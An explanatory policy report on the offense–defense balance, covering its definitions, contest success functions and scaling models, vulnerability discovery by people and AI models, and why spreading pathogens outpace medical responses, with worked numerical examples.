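# The offense–defense balance in biological weapons and cyberattack, and how policy shifts it

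## What the offense–defense balance is

The offense–defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where scholars have used it to explain outbreaks of war from ancient China to nineteenth-century Europe. Writers on security have since applied it to computer intrusion, terrorism and biological weapons. A common rule of thumb for land warfare favors the defender, holding that an invading force needs to be about three times the size of the force it attacks. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that attackers are commonly believed to have the advantage in computer networks, though he finds no consensus.

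Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the idea its modern form in 1978 in his work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, so they arm in turn. Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is, and Huntley and Shives's *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance* applies both to computing. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage. If defending against a threat costs less than posing it, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors much, and there is little to drive an arms race. If attack is cheaper, even a state that wants nothing from its neighbors has reason to buy offensive forces, and the neighbors cannot tell why it bought them.

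The other variable is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. A fort is clearly defensive because it cannot advance into enemy territory. Lynn-Jones (2001) points out in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that military bridging equipment is a rare clear case on the offensive side, since armies mainly need it to cross rivers in enemy territory. Most cases are harder to classify. For example, the skills for testing a computer network's defenses are also the skills for breaking into it. In Jervis's worst case, attack has the advantage and nobody can tell an aggressor's preparations from a frightened neighbor's. The phrase "offense–defense balance" refers only to whether attack or defense has the advantage.

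### Defining the advantage by cost

Lynn-Jones treats the balance as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. In an example from his 1995 article, a state that must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million faces a balance of 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, propose a similar ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. In both versions, a larger number means a stronger defense.

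In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that the two formulas are not interchangeable. Lynn-Jones's version assumes the same ratio at every level of spending. If $3 million is just enough against $1 million, then $300 million must be just enough against $100 million. Nothing about war or computing guarantees this. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a defender building a wall along a border. The first half adds little protection because attackers can go around it, so the second half adds much more for the same price. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the assumption, without remarking on it, because they tie the ratio to the forces the defender actually has, which lets it vary with the size of the defense.

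Lynn-Jones himself later allowed for this possibility. In 2001 he imagined measuring the balance at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons at prevailing prices, and an attacking commander would get a growing sum. The exercise would continue until the attacker won a set share of the time, perhaps 70 or 90 percent. In a footnote he suggested trying it with forces of different sizes, in case the result depended on size.

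Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, widens the definition to include what each side stands to gain, comparing the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gang spends $1 million on an extortion that earns it $1.5 million, while the target company spends $5 million on defenses that keep a $100 million business running. If only costs count, the attacker has a five-to-one advantage. If benefits count too, the gang nets $0.5 million and the company nets $95 million, so the company has good reason to keep paying for security.

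Slayton's measure, which counts benefits as well as costs, is a better guide to behavior than cost alone. It accounts for cases like the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, where both sides valued what was at stake far more than what they spent on it. But it also makes the balance depend on motive. A rich target is more tempting than a poor one with the same locks, but no easier to break into. Comparing costs is therefore a better way to judge the relative ease of attack and defense, while benefits help explain who will choose to attack.

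The choice of definition can change the answer. Huntley and Shives describe a 2012 study by Patrick Malone that found offense cheaper than defense in computing, with offense-to-defense cost ratios of 1:1.32 in a general model and 1:4.3 and 1:7 in two case studies. They report that Slayton's approach to the same kind of data produced a different result.

### The contest success function

Garfinkel and Dafoe start a step further back, with the outcome of the attack. Let *A* stand for what the attacker invests, *D* for what the defender invests, and *S* for how well the attack succeeds. A contest success function, a tool they borrow from economics, gives the success an attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

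E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*S* can be a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as the area of territory captured, the number of machines disabled or the probability of getting in. This removes a second assumption from the older ratios, that a given outlay is certain either to win or to fail. *A* and *D* can be measured in money or in the sacrifice that each side feels. Money is fairly easy to count, while the sacrifice is much harder to measure but often closer to what drives each side's decisions.

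The function yields two measures of the balance. Ratio-for-success compares the defender's spending with the least the attacker would need in order to expect some chosen level of success, *S\**:

ratio-for-success = *D* / *A\**, where *A\** is the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S\**

Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's figure on top so that a larger number means an easier attack, which turns Lynn-Jones's 3:1 into one-third. Success-from-a-ratio runs the calculation the other way. It fixes how the two budgets compare and asks how well the attack goes:

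success-from-a-ratio = *F*(*D*/*k*, *D*), where the defender spends *k* times as much as the attacker

With *k* = 1, the two sides spend the same.

Two hypothetical functions illustrate this. In both, spending is in millions of dollars and *S* is the attacker's probability of success. If *F* = *A*/(*A* + *D*), the attacker must always spend three times as much as the defender to reach a probability of 0.75, and equal budgets always give even odds, so Lynn-Jones's single ratio works well. The second function, *F* = *A*/(*A* + *D*²), squares the defender's contribution, so each new dollar of defense makes existing defense spending more effective.

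| Defender spends | Attacker needs for a 0.75 chance, *A*/(*A* + *D*) | Attacker needs for a 0.75 chance, *A*/(*A* + *D*²) | Attacker's chance with equal budgets, *A*/(*A* + *D*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | 0.50 |
| $2 million | $6 million | $12 million | 0.33 |
| $10 million | $30 million | $300 million | 0.09 |

An observer with data only from the $1 million level would report a balance of 3:1 in both worlds. At $10 million, the attacker must spend ten times as much in one world as in the other. So a ratio measured at one level of spending doesn't show what happens when both sides double their budgets, or when a new technology makes every dollar on both sides more effective. Real functions may bend more than once; in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, growth in investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

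### First strikes, damage and frequency

Jervis used offensive advantage to cover both how much a dollar spent on attack achieves against a dollar spent on defense and whether it is better to move first. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating the gain from moving first as a separate concept, first-strike advantage, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept the separation. The distinction matters because two states with unprotected missiles may each do best by firing first, even if conquering the other would take far more resources than holding it off.

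How easy an attack is doesn't determine how much damage it does. Defacing a website is easy and does little harm, while starting an epidemic on purpose might be very hard and kill millions. A government that spent its money defending against the easiest attacks would prioritize websites over epidemics. Lohn finds that people use "offense–defense balance" to describe the stability of relations between states, spending, damage, the power to coerce, and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition covering all of these is feasible or even desirable.

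How often attacks happen depends on the offense–defense balance, but also on how many people want to attack, what they would gain and whether they expect punishment. The classic prediction of offense–defense theory is that war is more likely when offense has the advantage. According to Lynn-Jones, critics tested various definitions of the balance against the frequency of wars and the outcomes of battles, and concluded that the theory failed.

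A greater offensive advantage does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst somewhere in the middle, and better than that when offense has a large advantage, even though war is then likely. The model is about two states arming against each other, so it provides little reassurance about a small group that wants to cause deaths and has no territory to lose.

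### Whose attack, and for what

*F* is undefined until we specify what counts as success and who is spending. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe sometimes prefer to speak of "an" offense–defense balance rather than "the" balance, and Slayton thinks the term makes sense only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Breaking into an information system, she observes, is often cheap, but making the machinery it controls fail in a chosen way requires knowledge of that machinery, which is expensive to get. The same attacker therefore faces a different balance on the same network depending on the goal. Likewise, in biology, poisoning a handful of people and starting a self-sustaining epidemic are separate goals, and the defenses against them have little in common.

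The balance depends as much on who the attacker and defender are as on their goals. Lohn lists states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and disgruntled employees as attackers, and their targets vary as widely. The same gang may have little chance against a bank with round-the-clock security staff but a good chance against a small firm that cannot afford security staff.

The target and the defender are also often different parties. A company may buy antivirus software from one supplier and protection against denial-of-service attacks from another, and it relies on the makers of its other software to fix their own flaws. Any figure for *D* therefore depends on whose spending it includes. Deciding whose spending to include is even harder for infectious disease, because the person exposed to a pathogen spends almost nothing on defense, and the health agencies, laboratories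 and vaccine makers that do spend may be in another country.

### Terms from computing and from epidemics

Cyberattack and defense depend largely on vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects only the machines on which it is installed, so customers can remain exposed even when the software maker releases it on time. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about but the people who could repair it do not.

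An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. For example, it might read a program's code, run a test, and try something else when the test fails. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, are public. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

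The central quantity for an infectious disease is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people one infected person infects. At *R* = 2, new cases double with each round of infection, so a single case leads to about a thousand new ones in the tenth round alone. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test used against a disease agent. A vaccine protects people roughly as a patch protects machines, except that a factory has to make every dose.

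### A variable, or a property of the technology?

Scholars have long disagreed about what determines the offense–defense balance. Lynn-Jones sorts their answers by how many factors they include. In the narrowest view, the technology available to states determines a single balance for the whole international system. Siege cannons, for example, made castles easier to attack, and because inventions spread quickly, they did so for everybody. Broader views add geography, nationalism and the domestic structure of states. In the view furthest from the technological one, the most important influences are military skill and how states use their forces, so two countries with identical weapons can face quite different balances. Lynn-Jones defended the narrow view in 1995, but by 2001 he was advising scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance, partly because the technological version is so hard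 to measure.

In biology and computing, the dispute is about how much governments can change the balance. This report tests the claim that they can change it a good deal through investment, law and institutions. The rival view is that the technology determines the balance, because pathogens spread and software has flaws, and governments can adapt to these facts but cannot change them.

Slayton supports the claim for computing. She attributes offense's apparent advantage mainly to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management, which they can improve. Huntley and Shives add that people can change the digital terrain itself, unlike a mountain range. Lohn argues that whichever side is ahead now, the aim should be technology and policy that push the balance further toward defense.

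The political scientist Stephen Van Evera defines the offense–defense balance so broadly that it includes doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy along with weapons. His critics complain that this makes his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, close to a tautology. Counting good policy as part of the balance would likewise make it true by definition that policy shifts the balance. That claim has content only if the balance means the relative ease of attack and defense, judged by costs and outcomes, and policy is one possible cause of it among several.

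On that reading, if technology alone sets the balance, defenders who face the same attackers with the same tools and spend the same amount should fare about equally well, and the balance should shift only with new inventions. If policy also moves it, well-run defenders should fare differently from badly run ones under the same technology, and a new law or public program should change costs or outcomes. Both views could be partly right. Technology and nature may set a range, and policy may determine where the balance falls within it. That range could be much wider for software than for pathogens.

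## How the balance changes when both sides invest more

If two neighboring countries both double their armies, each becomes a more dangerous invader and a harder country to invade, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The same is true when attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this the question of how the balance scales. Scaling is offensive if attacks become more successful as both sides' budgets grow in a fixed ratio, and defensive if they become less successful. In their models, invasions and attacks on software both scale offensively at first and defensively later, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

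The pattern helps in thinking about new technology because a better tool can have the same effect as a larger budget. Some inventions change how well a given amount of attack does against a given amount of defense, as machine guns and barbed wire had by the First World War. A program that finds software flaws twice as fast may instead double each side's effective investment without changing that relationship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have paid too little attention to this second effect, and they expect automation to make it harder to ignore.

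### A model of the search for software flaws

The software model covers a fixed period in which an attacker and a defender search the same system:

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in the system. *A* and *D* are again the attacker's and defender's investments, measured here in search effort, where one unit is the effort expected to yield one discovery. *S* is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in patching the system.

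The term min(*N*, *A*) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, capped at *N*, the total number of flaws. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. Multiplying the two gives the number of flaws found by the attacker that are still open, if neither side's finds depend on the other's.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the model gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
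|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both efforts equal *x*, the formula reduces to *x* − *x*²/*N*, which peaks at *x* = *N*/2, when each side can find half the flaws. Ratio-for-success, the measure based on spending, turns at the same point. With ten flaws, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort to expect one zero-day against a defender's 2, 2 units against 5, and 5 units against 8. Once the defender's effort passes 9, the attacker cannot expect a zero-day with any amount of effort.

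Unequal budgets change the height of the curve. An attacker with 8 units against a defender's 2 expects 6.4 zero-days, and if they swap budgets the attacker expects only 0.4. If the attacker always spends four times as much as the defender, it expects 6.4 zero-days when the defender spends 2 units, 7.5 at 2.5 units, 5 at 5 units, and none at 10 units. Even with the larger budget, the attacker eventually runs out of flaws to find.

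Defenders benefit from spending more even in the offensive phase. In the model, each extra unit of defense removes *A*/*N* zero-days. If the attacker stays at 2 units and the defender goes from 2 to 5, expected zero-days fall from 1.6 to 1. Attackers gain in this phase only because their own effort is growing too, so a policy that strengthened defenders alone would help at any point on the curve. The benefit is small when attackers put in little effort, which may be why early spending on defense can look wasted.

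Counting zero-days also understates the defender's problem when one flaw is enough to get in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) restates the scaling result and points out that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. Suppose each side finds exactly eight of a system's ten flaws at random. The attacker has no zero-day only if both found the same eight, a 1 in 45 chance. If each side finds nine, the chance is still only 1 in 10. By this measure, the attacker keeps its advantage until the defender has found almost every flaw.

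### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the rise and fall with two mechanisms. The first is gap exploitation. While both sides cover little of the attack surface, an attacker will usually find points the defender has left uncovered, and will find more of them with more effort. The second is defensive saturation. The attack surface is finite, so a defender who keeps investing eventually covers nearly all of it, and a larger attack then lands mostly on protected points.

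In their model of a ground invasion, adding troops to both sides also helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In one example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most one unit of troops from each side. At each point, only the attackers in excess of twice the number of defenders get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, meets 0.1 units there, and gets 0.8 units through. With 3 units each, the attacker gets 0.4 units through at each of three points, or 1.2 units in total. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, and no attackers get through.

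The defender needs only half of full coverage here because holding ground is easier than taking it. In software, partly finding a flaw gives no protection. The invasion result doesn't seem to depend on the model's simplicity. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a far more detailed model, built by Stephen Biddle and colleagues in 1991 with several dozen parameters, also predicts offensive-then-defensive scaling.

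### Diminishing returns and new code

For simplicity, the software model assumes that returns to effort are linear until all the flaws are found, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine each assumption in an appendix and conclude that reasonable adjustments leave the basic mechanism intact. The adjustments can still shift the turning point substantially.

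Returns to effort are probably not linear, because the last flaws in a program are likely to be harder to find than the first. If each unit of effort instead turns up a tenth of the flaws that side hasn't yet found, then with ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker's expected zero-days still peak at about 2.5, but at 7 units of effort each rather than the 5 under linear returns. They then fall slowly, to 2.3 at 10 units, 1.1 at 20 and 0.4 at 30, without ever reaching zero. More investment by both sides still eventually favors the defender, but it takes much more effort to bring the expected number of zero-days close to zero.

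The evidence on returns is mixed. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, reasoned that if flaws were getting scarcer and harder to fix, the rate of fixing should fall. They examined reports of 292 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which is closer to linear than to diminishing returns. However, the data cover repairs, which may not reflect how hard the flaws were to find.

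For AI models, an experimenter can set the effort directly. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models with increasing budgets, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The most productive model found 51 distinct bugs with its first million tokens per campaign and 116 with three million, about 2.3 times as many for triple the budget. Another model found nothing new in the last million. Returns clearly diminish, but for the most productive model they had not diminished much by three million tokens.

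The assumption that no new flaws appear is the least realistic of the three, because software makers keep releasing code. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run conclusion depends on defenders finding most flaws faster than new ones arrive. Their general model also has only one round of investment, and they hypothesize, but do not test, that several rounds would not change the pattern. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) instead models discovery as a race over time. Attacker and defender each find a given flaw at a random time, which tends to come sooner the more effort that side makes.

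When software keeps gaining new flaws, faster searching by both sides can reduce the number of zero-days the attacker holds. In a hypothetical case, software gains ten new flaws a month, and each side takes two months on average to find any given flaw. Because the sides are equally fast, the attacker finds five of each month's ten flaws first. Each stays usable until the defender finds it too, which takes another two months on average, so in the long run the attacker holds about ten zero-days at any time. If both sides search twice as fast, the attacker still finds five first, but each stays usable for only a month on average, and the attacker's stock falls to about five.

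When new flaws appear at a steady rate, defenders never eliminate the attacker's stock of zero-days. If both sides search faster, each zero-day lasts less time, but the attacker still finds the same number of flaws first. Halving the number of new flaws would cut the attacker's stock by as much as doubling both sides' search speed. Policy can therefore target software development as well as the search, since development rules and habits affect how many flaws get written.

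Recent data on the inflow of new flaws are hard to interpret. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for the Node.js programming environment, looked for security advisories reporting a type of flaw that had already been patched in the same package, in a version released after that patch. Almost half of 2026 advisories fit this description, compared with at most 10 percent in each year through 2024. Among AI agents and tools, the median gap between such advisories was 11 days. The study raises two possible explanations. Developers may be writing new flaws with AI assistance as fast as they remove old ones, or AI-assisted searches may be exposing a backlog. These explanations have opposite implications for whether defenders are catching up.

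The formula also treats a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to check the report, write a patch and get people to install it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charted the figures from Project Glasswing, a flaw-finding effort by the AI company Anthropic, from 23,019 finds down to 88 advisories. *D* should therefore measure flaws repaired, which can lag far behind flaws found.

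### How often two parties find the same flaw

The defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If they always found flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with no zero-days at any level of investment, and the offensive phase would disappear. Partial correlation between their finds helps less. In the example with ten flaws and 2 units of effort per side, the defender would find 20 percent of the flaws the attacker finds by chance alone. If shared methods raise that to 40 percent, expected zero-days fall from 1.6 to 1.2.

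Two parties do sometimes find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until researchers at Google and at a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other. Three studies differ on how typical that is.

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, estimated indirectly how likely a flaw is to be rediscovered. He assumed that anyone searching is equally likely to find any remaining flaw, so the chance that somebody finds a particular one can't exceed the share of all flaws that people ever find. To test whether flaws were running out, he used ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to track discoveries in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 over time. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery.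 If the supply isn't shrinking, the total is effectively unlimited, and two people will rarely find the same flaw. On this view, patching one flaw does little to stop attackers, who will mostly know of others.

Rescorla's argument is weaker than it looks as evidence that flaws never run out. His margins of error were so large that he could have missed a real decline in discoveries. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, discoveries of those from 1999 did clearly decline. The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking, and his data could not separate that effect from the number of flaws left.

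The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used a much rarer source, data on more than 200 zero-days and exploits from 2002 to 2016. Grigsby and Laskai, in *Report Watch Vol. II*, explain that the data came from a vulnerability research group that the RAND study does not name. On average, 5.76 percent of the vulnerabilities became publicly known through someone else's discovery within a year, and under 1 percent within 90 days. Someone was keeping these flaws secret, so they are close to what the model describes. But the collection is small and comes from one group, and the study could not count cases where a second finder also stayed silent.

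Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties. The overall rate was 12.7 percent:

| Software | Share of vulnerabilities with a second finder |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
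| OpenSSL | about 3% (2 of 57) |

Herr and colleagues' first version gave rediscovery rates about 3 percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. The Chrome figure included duplicates that Google's own testing tools generated and repeat reports from the same person. The corrected rates still mostly measure overlap between defenders, because Herr and colleagues could observe only people who reported what they found. They also stopped counting when a flaw became public, because people then have little reason to report it again. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which hints that researchers were looking in the same places at the same time.

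In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender also finds is *D*/*N*, the same as the share of all flaws that the defender finds. On that assumption, the 2017 rates would mean that defenders found between a twentieth and a fifth of all flaws over the periods studied. If the discoveries were positively correlated, the true share was smaller. In either case, software was on the rising part of the curve, where growth on both sides favors the attacker. This is a rough inference, given what the studies leave out, but no plausible correction to these numbers brings defenders near saturation in 2017.

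### Rediscovery by AI tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people working in their own ways. If so, automation could favor the defender even before saturation. Researchers can now test for this overlap by running several AI models on the same code.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the models together found 265 confirmed security flaws over two runs of each configuration. At least two models found each flaw, except for 38 (14 percent) that only one model found. But the best configuration found only 160 of the 265, and a single run missed roughly 9 to 32 percent of what the same model found in two. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for publicly disclosed flaws that AI had originally discovered. Other models could find most of them again, but not in a single run.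 Four passes found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one pass, and dividing the passes among different models helped further. The models were given the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than searching a whole program.

Overlap seems greatest for familiar flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, ran each model five times on the same tasks. When a model found a flaw that the company's scanner also reports, the flaw turned up in all five runs 85 percent of the time. About half of the models' other reports appeared in only one run, though some may have been false alarms. *QuiLL* (2025), which tested older models, found that nearly all of them recognized certain flaws, while none could explain certain others.

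Weaker models may find few of the flaws at the edge of what the best model can find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws associated with Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, giving each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that a defender with a weaker model can't rely on finding the same flaws as an attacker with a stronger one.

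These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2017, because several models searching the same code at the same time will overlap more than people scattered across years and projects. But for flaws that many tools can find, they do support Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion. If both sides have similar tools with similar blind spots, the defender can reach saturation in practice by repairing only the flaws those tools can find. A better model can then find more flaws, and the search starts again from a larger *N*.

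### What a field needs for saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from troops and software to any attack surface that divides into separate points. They list four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it might also arise without them:

- A defender who covers a point as fully as possible stops nearly every attack there (local defense superiority).
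- At some level of investment, the defender can cover every point that fully (defensive saturation).
- At some lower level, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point (gap exploitation).
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one (aggregative success).

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that relies on interceptor missiles. The points it must cover are the paths an incoming missile could take to the ship. An interceptor that hits its target stops the missile, so the first condition holds. To saturate the defense, the ship would need something like a wall of interceptors across every path. But that many interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another, and a ship can store and launch only a limited number.

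Without saturation, the attacker gains from growth on both sides indefinitely. If the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D* interceptors, spread evenly among them, the expected number of hits is

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

where *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. Suppose *P* is 0.8, *Q* is 1, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Four percent of the missiles get through. That is 4 hits from 100 missiles and 40 hits from 1,000, even though the defender has also spent ten times as much. The defender can improve matters by buying more interceptors per missile or better ones, but matching the attacker's growth won't bring it to a turning point.

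Whether defense against drone swarms would reach saturation is less clear. Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is plausible but far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens for future work. Saturation looks like the difficult condition to meet there too, because a defender would need protection against every agent an attacker might choose.

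## Why a spreading pathogen outruns the response

In the models of troops, missiles and software flaws, an attack grows only if the attacker invests more. But a contagious pathogen spreads from person to person, so the attack keeps growing after the attacker has stopped work. Meanwhile, the defender has to notice the outbreak, identify its cause and protect a very large number of people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects much of the damage to come before any response is possible, unless the response is "lightning quick (which it rarely is)." He thinks new technology could eventually shift the balance toward defense, but he wants prevention to be the main protection until then. His company sells AI models with preventive safeguards built in, so he has a stake in that conclusion. Simple arithmetic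 supports his point about speed, which doesn't depend on his position.

### Five asymmetries

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by RAND's Casey Aveggio and three colleagues, identifies five broad asymmetries, which Turner summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Four favor the attacker: pathogens spread quickly, attack costs less than defense, the range of possible threats is wide, and attackers can tolerate more failure. The fifth, access to tools and knowledge, favors the defender. The RAND team concluded that biology currently gives offense a distinct advantage.

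Aveggio and colleagues describe the asymmetries but don't measure how much each one matters, so the four-to-one count doesn't establish the overall balance. Speed might outweigh the other four together, or a large enough lead in resources might offset it. The items also overlap, since defense is expensive partly because there are so many threats to prepare for. And the list can't be used to predict what would happen if both sides doubled their investment.

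Turner suggests that synthesizing a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, with no end to the spending. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacker's covers only synthesis, not skilled people or failed attempts, while the defender's spending also protects against natural epidemics and every other attacker. But even if a complete attack cost a hundred times as much as the synthesis, it would still cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than the defense.

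A small attack can also cause a large and lasting rise in defense spending. According to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, the US federal biodefense budget was nearly 11 times larger thirteen years after the 2001 anthrax attacks than at the time of the attacks.

A plotter whose experiment fails may be able to try again, but one whom the police catch probably can't. Tolerance for failure is clearer across many attackers, because most can fail and one can still succeed. If 50 hypothetical groups each had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64 percent. Even then, a pathogen that gets past every preventive measure causes a catastrophe only if the response fails to contain it, so Turner's claim that defense can't fail even once is too strong.

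Defenders have one advantage, which is that they can draw on money, laboratories and open science, while attackers have to work in secret. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use. After a release, its value depends on whether defenders can use their money and knowledge to gain time.

### What a delay costs

Suppose 100 people are infected on day 0 of an outbreak, and the number doubles every five days. By day 50 it has reached 102,400, and by day 60 it has reached 409,600. A government that needs 60 days to act instead of 50 therefore faces an outbreak four times as large, whether it lost the ten days to slow detection, a late decision or a delayed shipment.

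To stop the growth, the defender has to bring the reproduction number, *R*, below 1. If protective measures block a share *c* of transmission, each infected person infects *R* × (1 − *c*) others on average. That falls below 1 when

*c* > 1 − 1/*R*

The defender must block more than half of transmission when *R* = 2, two-thirds when *R* = 3, and five-sixths when *R* = 6.

If *R* is 3 in the invented outbreak, a doubling time of five days means that each round of infection takes just under eight days. The number of people infected on day 60 then depends on how much transmission the measures block and when they begin:

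| Share of transmission blocked | Infected on day 60, measures from day 30 | Infected on day 60, measures from day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 409,600 | 409,600 |
| 50% | about 30,000 | about 71,000 |
| 67% (exactly two-thirds) | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 75% | about 2,200 | about 12,400 |

Measures that fall short of the threshold are still worth having. If half of transmission is blocked from day 30, the outbreak keeps growing, but on day 60 it is less than a tenth of the size it would have been unchecked. Even the strongest measures in the table do much worse if they start ten days late.

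The threshold also gives the defender some room for error. An outbreak with *R* = 3 dies out even if nearly a third of transmission continues, whereas one missed flaw in software can let an attacker in. Measures that would be too weak alone can also succeed together. If masks cut transmission by half and cleaner air cuts the remainder by 40 percent, *R* falls from 3 to 0.9. But if people drop the measures while most of the population is still susceptible and the pathogen is still circulating, growth resumes.

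All of this assumes that somebody knows there is an outbreak. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) describes a "silent" scenario in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. A government that waited for sick people to appear in hospitals would miss the period when its measures could do the most good.

### Why a fast vaccine design is not a fast vaccine

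The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known example of a fast medical response, and testing, authorizing and manufacturing them took longer than designing them. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. The first volunteer received a dose in March, the large final trial began in July, and the US regulator authorized the vaccine in December. Manufacturing had started before authorization, but most of the world's people still waited until 2021 or later for a first dose.

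Designing the vaccine took a few days out of about eleven months. An AI model that designed it instantly would have saved only those days, unless it also shortened the trials or sped up production. Saving two months on trials and manufacture would matter far more. If cases double every five days, they double twelve times in two months, which is about a 4,000-fold increase.

If it kept doubling at that rate, the hypothetical outbreak would grow from 100 people to more than the world's population in about 131 days. Real epidemics slow down well before that, because people become immune or start avoiding one another. But a vaccine that takes eleven months would still arrive after most of the damage, unless other measures had slowed the outbreak first. COVID-19 spread widely even with vaccines and other measures in place.

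aghuff, in *The Defender's Advantage*, a Substack series on synthetic biology, disagrees that defenders are bound to be slower. The series argues that an attacker must succeed at one specific thing in secret, and that well-governed and well-funded synthetic biology lets the defender move at a speed the attacker can't match. That is plausible for designing a vaccine, since defenders can use many laboratories and share results openly. It is much less convincing for the stages that took most of 2020. Once a pathogen is spreading, the defender's competitor is the epidemic's doubling time, however slowly the attacker worked beforehand.

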